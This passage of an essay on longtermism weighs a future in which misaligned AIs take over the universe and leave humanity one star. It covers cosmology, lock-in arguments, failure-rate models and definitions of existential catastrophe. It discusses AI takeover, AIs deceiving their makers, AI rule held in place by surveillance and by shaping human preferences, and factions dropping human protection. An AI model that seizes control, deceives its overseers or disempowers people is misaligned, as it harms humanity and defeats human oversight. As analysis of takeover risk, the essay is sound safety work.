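The reachable region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year a year. The region's volume therefore shrinks each year by 3/(16.5 × 10⁹), or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion and estimates the loss at about three galaxies a year.

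| Delay | Fraction lost | Galaxies lost, out of 17.5 billion | Galaxies lost, out of 4.13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| One year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 | 0.75 |
| One thousand years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,200 | 750 |

The last column assumes that probes lose the same proportion of reachable galaxies as light does, which Ord finds is roughly true for any steady speed above 2% of light speed. People also quote a loss of slightly more than one galaxy a year, which is the approximate result of counting only bright galaxies, out to 16.5 billion light years. All of these figures are averages. Galaxies go out of reach in whole groups and clusters, so a month's delay would usually lose none and occasionally lose hundreds at once.

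A month's delay, Greenblatt's likely upper limit for sheltering everyone, would therefore lose far less than a billionth of the endowment. Nesov has suggested that humanity could wait a thousand years before creating superintelligence, which would lose about a five-millionth. Bostrom (2003) measured the loss in potential lives, which makes it sound much larger, but the proportion of the future lost is the same.

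Very long delays would matter more. Ord estimates a loss of about 0.02% of the reachable universe after a million years, 2% after a hundred million and 20% after a billion.

### What a small holding limits

A civilisation with perfect technology and one star would still have a fixed amount of matter and energy. Starlight is a wasteful way to use it, because stars radiate away less than 0.1% of their mass. According to Ord, matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. Feeding the whole Sun into a black hole this way would yield about 10⁴⁶ joules.

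At humanity's present power use of 12 trillion watts, that would last for about 3 × 10²⁵ years. A civilisation that used as much power as the Sun now gives off would use it up in less than a trillion years. Ord says on the website Five Books that the stars will have burned out in 100 trillion years. So the owners of one star could run a civilisation at today's power use until long after the stars have burned out, or one at the Sun's output that ends long before then. The AIs could run a civilisation at the Sun's output for billions of times longer.

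A civilisation with a larger share of the universe could last longer, but it would still eventually run out of resources. The last black holes evaporate after about 10¹⁰⁰ years, and Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, conclude that no civilisation can last forever if dark energy is constant.

Temperature limits how much computing can be done with a given amount of energy. A computer that erases a bit of information must give off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature of its surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the number of bits that a joule can erase. Deep space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and on Ord's figures it will cool to about 10⁻³⁰ degrees over the next 1.4 trillion years. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out that a civilisation could therefore do about 10³⁰ times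 as much computing with the same energy if it saved that energy for later.

Waiting for the universe to cool makes the one-star future look much better in absolute terms. The reachable universe contains about 4 × 10²⁰ stars in the worked example, so a patient civilisation with one star could in principle do a couple of billion times more computing than an impatient one that spent every star at today's temperature. It would have to keep its fuel unburnt for over a trillion years and compute extremely slowly to avoid warming itself up. Ord doubts that hardware could work reliably at such low temperatures, and notes that other researchers have disputed the whole strategy. AIs could also wait and gain by the same factor, so humanity's share of all the computing ever done would still be tiny.

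The speed of light and the shortage of matter both limit how large a mind could grow. As Nesov notes in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a mind that stays around one star avoids the delays between stars, whereas signals between the parts of a mind spread over several stars would take years. A fast-thinking AI would therefore not want to be much more spread out than one star, but a mind that thinks very slowly, in the cold, could tolerate the delays. Ord notes that the Virgo cluster, which gravity holds together, has about 1,000 galaxies. At 100 billion stars each, that is 10¹⁴ stars' worth of material for one project. Nobody confined to a single star could become a mind on that scale, no matter how well the AIs treated them.

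### Could anyone get there?

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design. At 99% of light speed, a probe that hit a grain of dust weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram would have to survive the equivalent of a grenade blast. They calculate the number of probes needed for one to arrive as *R* = exp(*dAρ*), where *d* is the distance, *A* is the probe's cross-section and *ρ* is the density of dangerous grains. For the furthest galaxies *R* is about 31, so they send 40 to be safe. But because the formula is exponential, ten times as much dust would raise the number to about 700 trillion for each galaxy. They say it would then be problematic to get beyond the Local Group. However, they assume that the probes have no shielding, and future engineers might well invent some.

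A rocket that brakes less efficiently than expected would need far more fuel. The probe must also still work after travelling for millions or billions of years. Ord thinks such journeys would be particularly difficult for living humans, but they would be less difficult for an AI that can travel as data in a few grams of storage.

If nobody can leave the Milky Way, far less is at stake. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the galaxy has about 250 billion stars, so one star for each living person would be a little over 3% of the total, which it would be strange to call almost nothing. A single star for all of humanity would still be only four trillionths. The claim that humanity loses nearly everything in a comfortable future is therefore safest if all humans share one star, and it depends much more on intergalactic travel if each person gets one.

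Settlement might also be possible but pointless. Anyone who travelled more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe could never come home or send a message back. Distant settlers might change so much that they no longer shared the aims of the civilisation that sent them. They would also be little help with a computing project at home, because they would have to send their results before the universe's expansion cut them off, while space was still relatively warm and computing took more energy. Ord estimates that a billion galaxies working to that deadline might contribute only about as much as one galaxy computing in 500 billion years' time.

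Armstrong and Sandberg reply that settling other galaxies would take only a few enthusiasts. Launching the probes uses so little energy that a religious movement, a group of utilitarians or a persecuted minority could eventually launch them alone. A government that had no use for other galaxies might still settle them to stop its enemies from getting there first. This seems a good answer to the idea that everyone would lose interest, at least if no central power can forbid the launch. But it doesn't show that most people would care whether the launch happened. Someone who values distant galaxies only for what they could bring home has little reason to mourn them, but the loss would be great for someone who wants good lives to exist there.

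### Rivals

Aliens might already hold part of the territory. If expanding civilisations arise about a billion light years apart and each keeps whatever it reaches first, a civilisation from Earth would get a region about a billion light years on each side. At Ord's density, that region holds some 900,000 galaxies. This is a tiny fraction of the 20 billion within reach, but a star for every living person would still be less than a ten-millionth of the region's stars.

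Delay would also matter more, because a civilisation that waited would lose territory to its neighbours as well as to the expansion of the universe. If civilisations expand at a fraction *f* of light speed and start *D* light years apart, one that delays by a year loses about 3*f*/*D* of what it could have reached. If *D* is a billion light years and *f* is close to 1, that is about one part in 330 million, roughly sixteen times the loss in an empty universe.

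We have seen no sign of other civilisations, which is some evidence that the universe isn't crowded with them. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago, and none seem to have arrived. Expanding civilisations may be very rare, which would leave more of the universe for humanity or its AIs. But such journeys may not be possible, in which case most of the universe would be out of humanity's reach anyway.

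Nesov argues that aliens would leave Earth's civilisation a substantial region in any case, because both sides would have perfected their technology long before they met. He adds that handing control to AI would give humans no advantage in dealing with the aliens, since humans' own superintelligence would be just as capable.

### If dark energy is changing

These distances assume that dark energy is constant, which recent observations have put in doubt. The team behind DESI, a survey that has measured distances to more than 20 million galaxies, combined its results with other data and found evidence, at a strength of 3 to 4 standard deviations, that dark energy varies. *ΛCDM* (2025) objects that the formula behind that result implies a very odd history, in which dark energy appears suddenly and fades again around our own time. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports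 that follow-up studies have not traced the signal to any single dataset, though its strength depends on the method of analysis. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports that a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars added to the evidence in September.

According to Ord, if dark energy weakened only a little, the number of galaxies within reach would still be finite. If it weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating permanently, travellers could keep reaching new galaxies forever, and a single star would be an even smaller share of what was available. But the travellers might find little worth having, because most matter may have decayed by the time they arrived, and they would eventually meet other civilisations on every side.

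The expansion could even reverse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted the observations with a simple model, which gives a 93.8% probability that the universe eventually collapses. That figure assumes the model is right, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes a collapse as only a remote possibility. A collapse would shorten the future for both AIs and humans. A small civilisation that had been saving its star for when the universe was colder might run out of time before then.

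## What would make the loss permanent

If AIs controlled the cosmos for only a thousand years, humanity would lose very little. The loss is enormous only if it lasts, which depends on whether the AIs' rule ever ends and whether humans gain anything when it does.

Three things could become permanent: who holds power, which values guide the powerful, and who owns which regions of space. One group of AIs might overthrow another that cared just as little about humans, without changing the human share. The same AIs might stay in power for a billion years but gradually change what they want to do with the galaxies. Or each galaxy's owners might keep it forever, whatever they came to value, because nobody could take it from them. Humans recover their influence only if power passes to them or to someone who wants them to have it, and only if something is left to hand over.

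### How an AI government could last

The most detailed argument that a government could last for an astronomically long time comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument doesn't require superintelligence. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

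The institution first has to store its goal without losing any of it. Written constitutions are bad at this because they leave out most of what their authors thought. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology, for example. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understood the goal, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders. Whenever a new dilemma came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of that mind and consult it. William MacAskill, who retells the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of having the Supreme Court interpret the US Constitution.

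Copying protects the stored mind from decay. Suppose the institution keeps *n* copies of every bit, checks them once a year, and corrects any that disagree with the majority. If each copy has an independent chance *p* of going wrong in a year, the probability that the majority goes wrong is at most (4*p*(1 − *p*))^(*n*/2), which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. With *p* at 1%, eleven copies reduce the yearly risk for each bit to about 4 in 10 billion, and 101 copies reduce it to less than 10⁻⁷⁰. A mind of 10¹⁵ bits could then last a trillion years with less than a 10⁻⁴³ chance of a single wrong bit. Better error-correcting codes need far less storage. Computers can also protect their calculations by doing each part several times on separate hardware and using the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then takes roughly *w* log *w* steps, which is practical even when *w* is huge.

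This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every bit in it at once, so the institution would also need to keep copies in distant places, and eventually around different stars. After that, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy the goal.

But an AI with a perfect record of its instructions might still not follow them. The institution's founders would have to solve the alignment problem, though Finnveden and colleagues think an easier version of it would be enough. The AI would need only roughly human ability. The founders could also use slow and expensive methods, because a dominant institution could forbid everyone else from building rival AIs less carefully.

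Aligned AIs might later drift, because they have to keep learning about the world. If their values are mixed up with their habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning could change those values. It could also shift the concepts their goals depend on. The institution could regularly reset AIs to their original state and have fresh copies supervise experienced ones. For important decisions, it could brief many copies in different ways and let them vote. It could also test AIs in simulated emergencies and inspect their internal workings. If it was still worried, it could ban whatever arguments caused the drift, or end philosophy and technological progress altogether.

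Finally, nobody else must be able to disrupt the arrangement. The argument assumes an institution that starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters wouldn't threaten it much, because asteroids and volcanoes do most of their global damage by blocking sunlight, and AIs could run on nuclear power. Loyal AIs could also watch everyone else. In 2022, renting hardware with about as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so running one AI on such hardware to watch each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year. But computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper every decade. The AIs might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Humans might also hope to regain their influence through the last two.

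Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and dominance solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift, because nobody can list every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. They are discussing what is feasible, and accept that perhaps almost no humans would want to build an institution they could never change.

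They also leave out what would happen after an AI takeover, the case that matters most here. Their argument assumes that someone solves alignment and then uses the solution. If misaligned AIs have taken over, humans failed to solve it, and the AIs may not know how to either. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that the first AGIs might delay building superintelligence, perhaps for decades, because they couldn't be sure it would share their aims. A commenter doubted this, seeing no reason for AIs to be so attached to their current values. But an AI can copy itself exactly, so it faces the alignment problem only when it wants a more capable successor, and if it has no rivals it can take as long as it likes to solve it.

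So most of the argument probably applies to a single dominant AI. It applies much less well to gradual disempowerment, where many firms and governments hand their work to different AIs, none of which has to be dominant.

### Why past governments are a poor guide

No government has lasted anywhere near a million years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. But past governments fell for reasons that might not apply to AIs, such as foreign conquest, the death of leaders, new technology and revolt.

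A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, unless it met aliens, and its leaders might not die. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Death may have done less to end dictatorships than this suggests. Anders Sandberg's analysis, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

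New technology would stop upsetting the political order once someone had invented everything worth inventing, and soldiers could not mutiny if the army consisted of loyal machines. MacAskill adds that rulers who could design the next generation's preferences would not need to suppress revolts, because nobody would want to revolt. The AIs could design human preferences too, and people might then stop wanting the rest of the universe, which would make the loss more secure without force.

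### The failure rate

Suppose the AIs' rule has the same chance *h* of failing each year. It survives *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*, which is about e^(−*hT*) when *h* is small. For an even chance of surviving that long, *h* has to be about ln 2/*T*.

| Years with an even chance of survival | Yearly failure rate *h* |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 million | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 billion | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
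| 150 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 trillion | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

These rates are very low. A government with an even chance of lasting 250 years has a yearly failure rate of about 0.3%. If that rate never changed, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about one in a trillion. This doesn't show that nothing could last a billion years, or that humans would only have to wait to regain influence.

That conclusion rests on the strong assumption that *h* stays constant. Rulers can use their time in power to make losing it less likely. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity": leaders who are very likely to keep power for ten years use those years to secure the next twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on.

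Suppose the first stage lasts a decade, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and every stage carries a 5% risk of failure. Twenty-seven stages would last more than a billion years in total, and the chance of surviving them all would be 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. If the risk instead stayed at 5% per decade, the chance of lasting a billion years would be around e^(−5,000,000).

If the yearly failure rate changes over time, the arrangement's chance of survival is e raised to minus the sum of all the yearly rates. If the rates fall quickly enough, that sum approaches a finite limit, and the arrangement has a real chance of never failing. An arrangement whose yearly risk of failure starts at 1% and falls steadily, halving every fifty years, has about a 49% chance of never failing, unless its resources run out.

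We also don't know what *h* is. Suppose AI rule is equally likely to be almost unbreakable or to have a 0.1% chance of failing each year. Its chance of lasting a billion years is then about one half. Someone who averaged the two rates and put 0.05% into the formula would instead get practically zero. So we can be very unsure whether AI rule would be stable and still think there is a substantial chance that it would last almost forever.

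The dangers would also vary over time, and the first years after a takeover might be the riskiest. Finnveden and colleagues expect that any meeting with aliens is probably billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, cosmic expansion will cut each cluster of galaxies off from the others, ending outside interference. But *h* could also rise, for example if some discovery made the AIs' goal meaningless. Every copy of the goal would then fail together, and error correction would be useless.

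The fall of an AI government may not restore any influence to humans. Suppose AI governments fall at a yearly rate *h*, and a fraction *q* of these changes give humans real influence. Humans then regain influence at a yearly rate of *qh*, so *qh* matters for them rather than *h*. If governments last a million years on average and one change in a thousand gives humans real influence, humans will wait a billion years on average.

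Humans also have to survive until they regain power. If a fraction *q* of the changes in AI rule return power to humans and a fraction *r* bring in rulers who kill them, the chance that humans recover before they die out is *q*/(*q* + *r*). If *q* is one in a thousand and *r* is one in a hundred, that chance is about 9%. These numbers are invented, but if they were right, humans who want to survive should hope that AI rule is stable, even though stability would also make their powerlessness permanent.

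### Who owns the galaxies

Control of territory might outlast both governments and values. MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. Later trades and gifts would still depend heavily on the first allocation. If settlers kept whatever they reached, the most powerful groups at the time would get nearly everything. If star systems were auctioned instead, the auction would favour whoever was richest. Either kind of allocation could happen soon after AI transforms industry.

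*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) also relies on defence being easy. If it is, different groups could permanently divide the universe among themselves, so the human share *s* could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Some people want to settle the rules for resources in space before anyone claims them. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes establishing internationally that the Outer Space Treaty makes it illegal to seize these resources, and designing a fair way to allocate them in case the treaty breaks down.

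One country might get far ahead before there is any agreement. In a 2026 discussion for Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson considered whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space, since SpaceX's Starship rocket could give it around 99% of the world's launch capacity. A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought whoever first started building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage, unless someone had already gained one through AGI. Another reader wasn't sure whether being first to settle the solar system would bring anything beyond the usual benefits of growing first.

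These proposals mainly address which humans get what. A human claim to a galaxy helps humanity only if AIs respect it or humans can defend it.

Defence looks easier than attack over very long distances. Suppose a civilisation in the Andromeda galaxy attacked the Milky Way from 2.5 million light years away. Its laser beams would arrive without warning, but the information used to aim them would by then be five million years old. The beams could hit a star, whose movements are predictable, but would probably miss a habitat that had been changing course at random.

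A missile travelling at 90% of light speed could correct its course as it approached, but it would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defenders would only need to push it slightly off target. An invasion fleet would have to brake in full view of the defenders, who would have a whole galaxy's industry, and then fight them with only what it had brought.

Space warfare may not favour the defender. In the 2025 talk *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are sure it does, and that their confidence surprises him. The most efficient structures might be too large to dodge a laser. An attacker that only wanted to destroy might find a way to set off chain reactions in its enemy's stars. Within a galaxy, where neighbouring stars are a few light years apart, an attacker's information would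 be only years out of date.

Easy defence would not help unarmed humans living around one star deep inside AI territory. It would mainly protect the AIs from anyone who might want to help the humans.

Even if attack were easy, cosmic expansion would eventually make ownership permanent. A human government that took over the whole Local Group after that point would control only about three billionths of the galaxies that Ord counts as reachable today. Humans who regained power earlier could reach much more, but they would find most of it occupied, and they could never recover the energy the AIs had already used.

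### Who would gain if the AIs' rule changed?

The AIs' values might drift. Since these AIs already care slightly about humans, drift could make them more generous or remove the little concern they have. The commenter who called human survival a fragile equilibrium worried about this. It may be less fragile once the AIs have finished expanding, because one star would then be a tiny part of what they owned. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for humans could become 400 trillion times less generous and still spare them a star. But its concern could also disappear, and there is no reason to expect random drift to favour humans. I expect most drift would change the AIs' interests but leave them in control of the same galaxies.

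Separate drift in millions of isolated clusters might favour humans in a few of them, but that would help only if those clusters already contained humans or records detailed enough to recreate them.

Deliberate reflection is more promising. AIs that thought hard about ethics might conclude that they ought to share. Finnveden and colleagues allow that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy far enough might end up behaving similarly, for example if there are moral facts to discover. In that case, only institutions that refused to do so would stay locked in to other values. But an AI could avoid the question, or discover what is right and not care. MacAskill notes that a dictator might eventually give up power, but thinks absolute rulers are less likely to reflect well, because nobody can make them listen to opposing arguments.

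If the AIs did decide to share, humans would gain a great deal, and the decision could come very late. AIs could settle the galaxies first and decide afterwards what to do with them, because the probes MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. On Ord's figures for delay, a message sent after a hundred million years of reflection could still reach about 98% of the galaxies that one sent today could. The distant AIs would have to obey the message and have left the resources unused until it arrived.

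Competition between AI factions would probably be worse for humans. In a talk on whether good values can survive competition, Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do. Other rivals could agree to avoid such waste, but locusts would have no reason to, because they care only about how fast they grow and consume.

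Carlsmith also points out that having to protect frail biological humans could be a unique vulnerability in a conflict. A faction that stopped protecting them might therefore have an advantage. Humans could benefit if two evenly matched factions both wanted their support, but they would have little to offer either side. Competition can also keep humans powerless even if no ruler stays in power. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi discusses futures that nobody chose, which could result from competition between digital minds or a rush to settle space. In such a future, power might keep changing hands without ever returning to humans.

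Humans might instead enhance themselves until they could compete. Uploaded humans could think faster, copy themselves and perhaps redesign their minds, and under Nesov's definition they would still belong to the future of humanity. But they would have only one star's worth of matter, while the AIs had billions of galaxies. A dominant AI would also have good reason to stop them from building a rival power or leaving. Enhancement might work better as a way to join the AIs' civilisation, though humans would gain real influence only if the AIs allowed capable newcomers to take part in its decisions.

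### Lock-in that protects humans

The AI stability that keeps humans powerless could also keep them alive. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that if AIs can prevent unintended drift in themselves and their descendants, even a minimal concern for humanity will last indefinitely. Humans living around a single star could then count on keeping that star.

Lock-in could protect a much larger share if humans arranged it before they lost power. MacAskill describes treaties that AI would enforce. Two countries would agree on terms and check that every military and police AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that groups who distrust each other could jointly design AIs to enforce a compromise. Such a treaty might reserve half the galaxies for humanity. The enforcers would want to uphold it for its own sake, which would also address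 the objection that a superintelligence has no reason to keep its promises.

Checking the enforcers would require reliably identifying an AI's goals. People who could do that would already have solved much of the alignment problem, and would be less likely to lose power in the first place. Such a treaty would therefore be most useful against gradual disempowerment, where humans start out with AIs that do roughly what they are told, and much less useful against AIs that were already deceiving their makers.

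Protection also has dangers. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep locusts from taking over, but he worries that such control could bring tyranny or stagnation. A treaty could also lock in the wrong terms. If frightened negotiators accepted a permanent 1% share for humanity, they would secure some 40 million galaxies and give up the rest for good. They could avoid this by guaranteeing humanity a minimum and leaving the rest open to later agreement. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that institutions in general could be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

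## Whether it meets the definitions of existential catastrophe

Suppose humans live comfortably around one star, AIs own everything else, and this never changes. This isn't an existential catastrophe if the term means extinction. It is one under most of the broader definitions, provided that the AIs' civilisation is worth nothing and that value grows in proportion to resources. Someone who rejects either assumption can reach the opposite conclusion using the same definition.

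Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, start with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, which is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They think this definition leaves too much out. In their example, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and makes rebellion impossible, and thousands of years later a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage was done when the regime became unbreakable. Similarly, if humanity were confined to one star and died out in a trillion years, it would be odd to say that the catastrophe happened then.

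In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will die out eventually, so only premature extinction could be a catastrophe. She also sees no reason to care about the species as such, and the best extinction-based definition she finds concerns the end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". On that definition, even an AI takeover that killed every human would not be an existential catastrophe if the AIs were sentient and lived on.

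### Bostrom's two sets of classes

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom treats existential risks as both global and "terminal". A terminal outcome either annihilates its victims or cripples them so badly that they have far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. His examples for a single person are death, severe brain damage and life imprisonment. Permanently losing influence over the cosmos fits this description better for someone who hopes to grow into a mind the size of a galaxy than for most people, who aspire to things like health, family and interesting work, all of which they could have around one star.

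The formal definition concerns potential, which is a more demanding standard. Besides extinction and the gradual loss of value in what Bostrom calls whimpers, it covers crunches and shrieks. In a crunch, humans survive but never develop into posthumanity, his term for a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. In a shriek, posthumanity is reached but realizes only an extremely narrow part of what is possible and desirable.

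A sudden AI takeover would most naturally count as a shriek, since Bostrom's examples of shrieks include a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its faulty goals. In a footnote he considers a case even closer to the one-star future, in which a superintelligence holds humanity back indefinitely. He classes this as a shriek too, unless the AI is so limited that it doesn't count as posthuman itself.

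But whether an outcome is a shriek depends on what is desirable, which Bostrom leaves open. He notes that a large part of what we want from a posthuman world may be that people alive today get to live in it. If so, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a disaster, because nearly everyone now alive would have died by then. The one-star future would do very well by that standard, as long as the AIs came soon and people survived the takeover.

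Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the definition. An existential risk now threatens either premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. His new classes depend on technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible:

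- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches it.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches it with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

Bostrom again uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. This includes the AIs in the one-star future, and they have mature technology, so that future isn't stagnation. It could be a flawed realisation. "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put things right later, and "dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value ever comes about. One of Bostrom's examples of a flawed realisation is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience. Another is a future with vast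 numbers of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient, so the AIs' happiness alone wouldn't rule out a flawed realisation.

If humans guided their AIs well until technology was mature and only then lost control, the one-star future would be a subsequent ruination. If "humanity" meant only humans and their descendants, that future might instead be stagnation, because the AIs could stop them from developing. But if the AIs shared their knowledge, humans would have mature technology and could use it on only one star.

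Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. For example, it might prevent a worse one. So even if the one-star future fits his definition, it may still be better than the realistic alternatives.

### Whose potential counts

Nesov thinks that leaving humanity only the solar system clearly meets Bostrom's definition. A commenter on his essay disagreed, because AIs that humans built are also Earth-originating intelligent life. The commenter argued that if those AIs do something wonderful with four billion galaxies, Earth-originating life has fulfilled its potential, and humans' small share is no more a catastrophe than any other minority's. Nesov disagrees because he doesn't count AIs with alien aims as part of humanity's future.

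Ord's *The Precipice*, as Convergence Analysis quotes it, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", while Bostrom's definition refers to "intelligent life". This difference matters less than it seems to, because Ord asks readers to count any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to as part of humanity, and Greaves treats the two wordings as essentially equivalent. Ord's condition that successors be moral agents could matter more. An AI that weighed moral arguments and acted on them would presumably meet it, but one that covered galaxies in paperclips and ignored every moral argument might not.

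Greaves cares more about how well lives go than about who is in charge. She thinks that if an intelligent and sentient species or AI replaced humans as the dominant power, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even AIs that felt nothing could avoid causing a catastrophe by creating large numbers of other beings with good lives.

On these broad definitions, whether the one-star future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what happens in the AIs' galaxies. The commenter who disagreed with Nesov suspected that most people who don't call the one-star future "doom" would change their minds if the rest of the universe became paperclips. He was optimistic that AIs kind enough to spare the solar system would also do broadly good things elsewhere.

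Someone who doesn't know whether the AIs' lives would have value can still call this future an existential *risk*. Bostrom argues that we should treat moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. An empty cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a lion lives there. Likewise, a future counts as an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if nothing would in fact be wrong with it.

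### How much loss is drastic

Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but he has in mind events that destroy most of our potential, so that "very little remains". Things don't have to get worse than they are today, because if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, locking in the present would be a catastrophe. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child may not suffer at the time, but their prospects are ruined. By the same reasoning, the one-star future could be a catastrophe even though it is much better than the present. The comparison is imperfect, because the child grows up and lives with the loss, whereas it is disputed whether losing the galaxies would make anyone worse off.

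Greaves suggests that an existential catastrophe might have to destroy 90% of the value at stake, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Another commenter on Nesov's essay usually uses the term for losses of more than 99.999%. He thinks a future that achieved 1% of our potential would still be unbelievably good, and he doesn't want to call it a catastrophe merely because a better one was possible.

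| Loss that counts as drastic | Human share *s* would have to be below | Galaxies, out of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 billion |
| 90% | 0.1 | 400 million |
| 99% | 0.01 | 40 million |
| 99.999% | 0.00001 | 40,000 |

These figures assume that value is proportional to resources and that the AIs' civilisation adds none. One star, or even one star for each person now alive, is far below every threshold, so the choice of threshold matters mainly for larger shares. If humans kept 5% of the galaxies, the loss would be an existential catastrophe at the 50% and 90% thresholds but not at the others. If they kept 0.1%, it would be an existential catastrophe at every threshold except 99.999%.

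It matters much more if value grows more slowly than resources. Suppose every tenfold increase over humanity's present power use adds the same amount of value. A star like the Sun gives off about 30 trillion times that power, which is 13.5 tenfold increases. All 4 × 10²⁰ stars in the reachable universe would add another 20.6. Humanity with one star would get 13.5/34.1, or about 40%, of the possible gain. Losing the other 60% is a catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one. If each person had a star, humanity would lose only about 31% of the possible gain, which isn't a catastrophe at any threshold in the table. Few people have such precise views about value, but many would agree that a second galaxy adds less than the first.

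The commenter who favoured 99.999% also proposed an absolute standard. His unit is the value of the happiest billion human lives in 2024, and he would count a future worth a thousand units or less as extremely bad compared with what was possible. He expected many disempowered futures to fall below this line. A long and comfortable one would exceed it, because eight billion people at a time, living eighty-year lives as happy as those, would add up to a trillion lives within ten thousand years, and the humans' star could support them for far longer.

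### When people already expected it

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their likelihood. They were trying to solve a problem with the word "permanent" in Bostrom's definition. Suppose humans have a 1% chance of someday recovering the galaxies from the AIs. If they do, the loss wasn't permanent, so it would be odd to say there had been an existential catastrophe. But the takeover was obviously the kind of event that people who worry about existential catastrophes want to prevent.

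On the expected-value definition, the takeover is a catastrophe because it destroys about 99% of the expected value. If the remaining chance then disappears, that is a second catastrophe. If humans recover the galaxies, the recovery is what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases expected value.

Greaves uses a similar example to argue against defining potential as the value of the best future that is still possible. A 1% chance of recovery leaves the best possible future as good as before, so under that definition the takeover destroys no potential. Greaves also rejects defining potential as what we could expect if humanity followed the best possible course of action, because this assumes away the cases that cause concern, such as dictatorships, where people behave badly. That definition would also have a strange result here if the AIs counted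 as part of humanity. The best course of action would then presumably include sharing the galaxies, so a takeover by AIs that never shared would leave humanity's potential intact. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value.

She makes the definition precise as follows. Let *V* be the value of the future, *C* the event in question, and *X* the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

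E(*V*) − E(*V* | *C*) > α [E(*V*) − E(*V* | *X*)]

where α is the fraction that counts as large. The left side is how much expected value the event removes, and the bracket on the right is how much humanity's extinction would remove.

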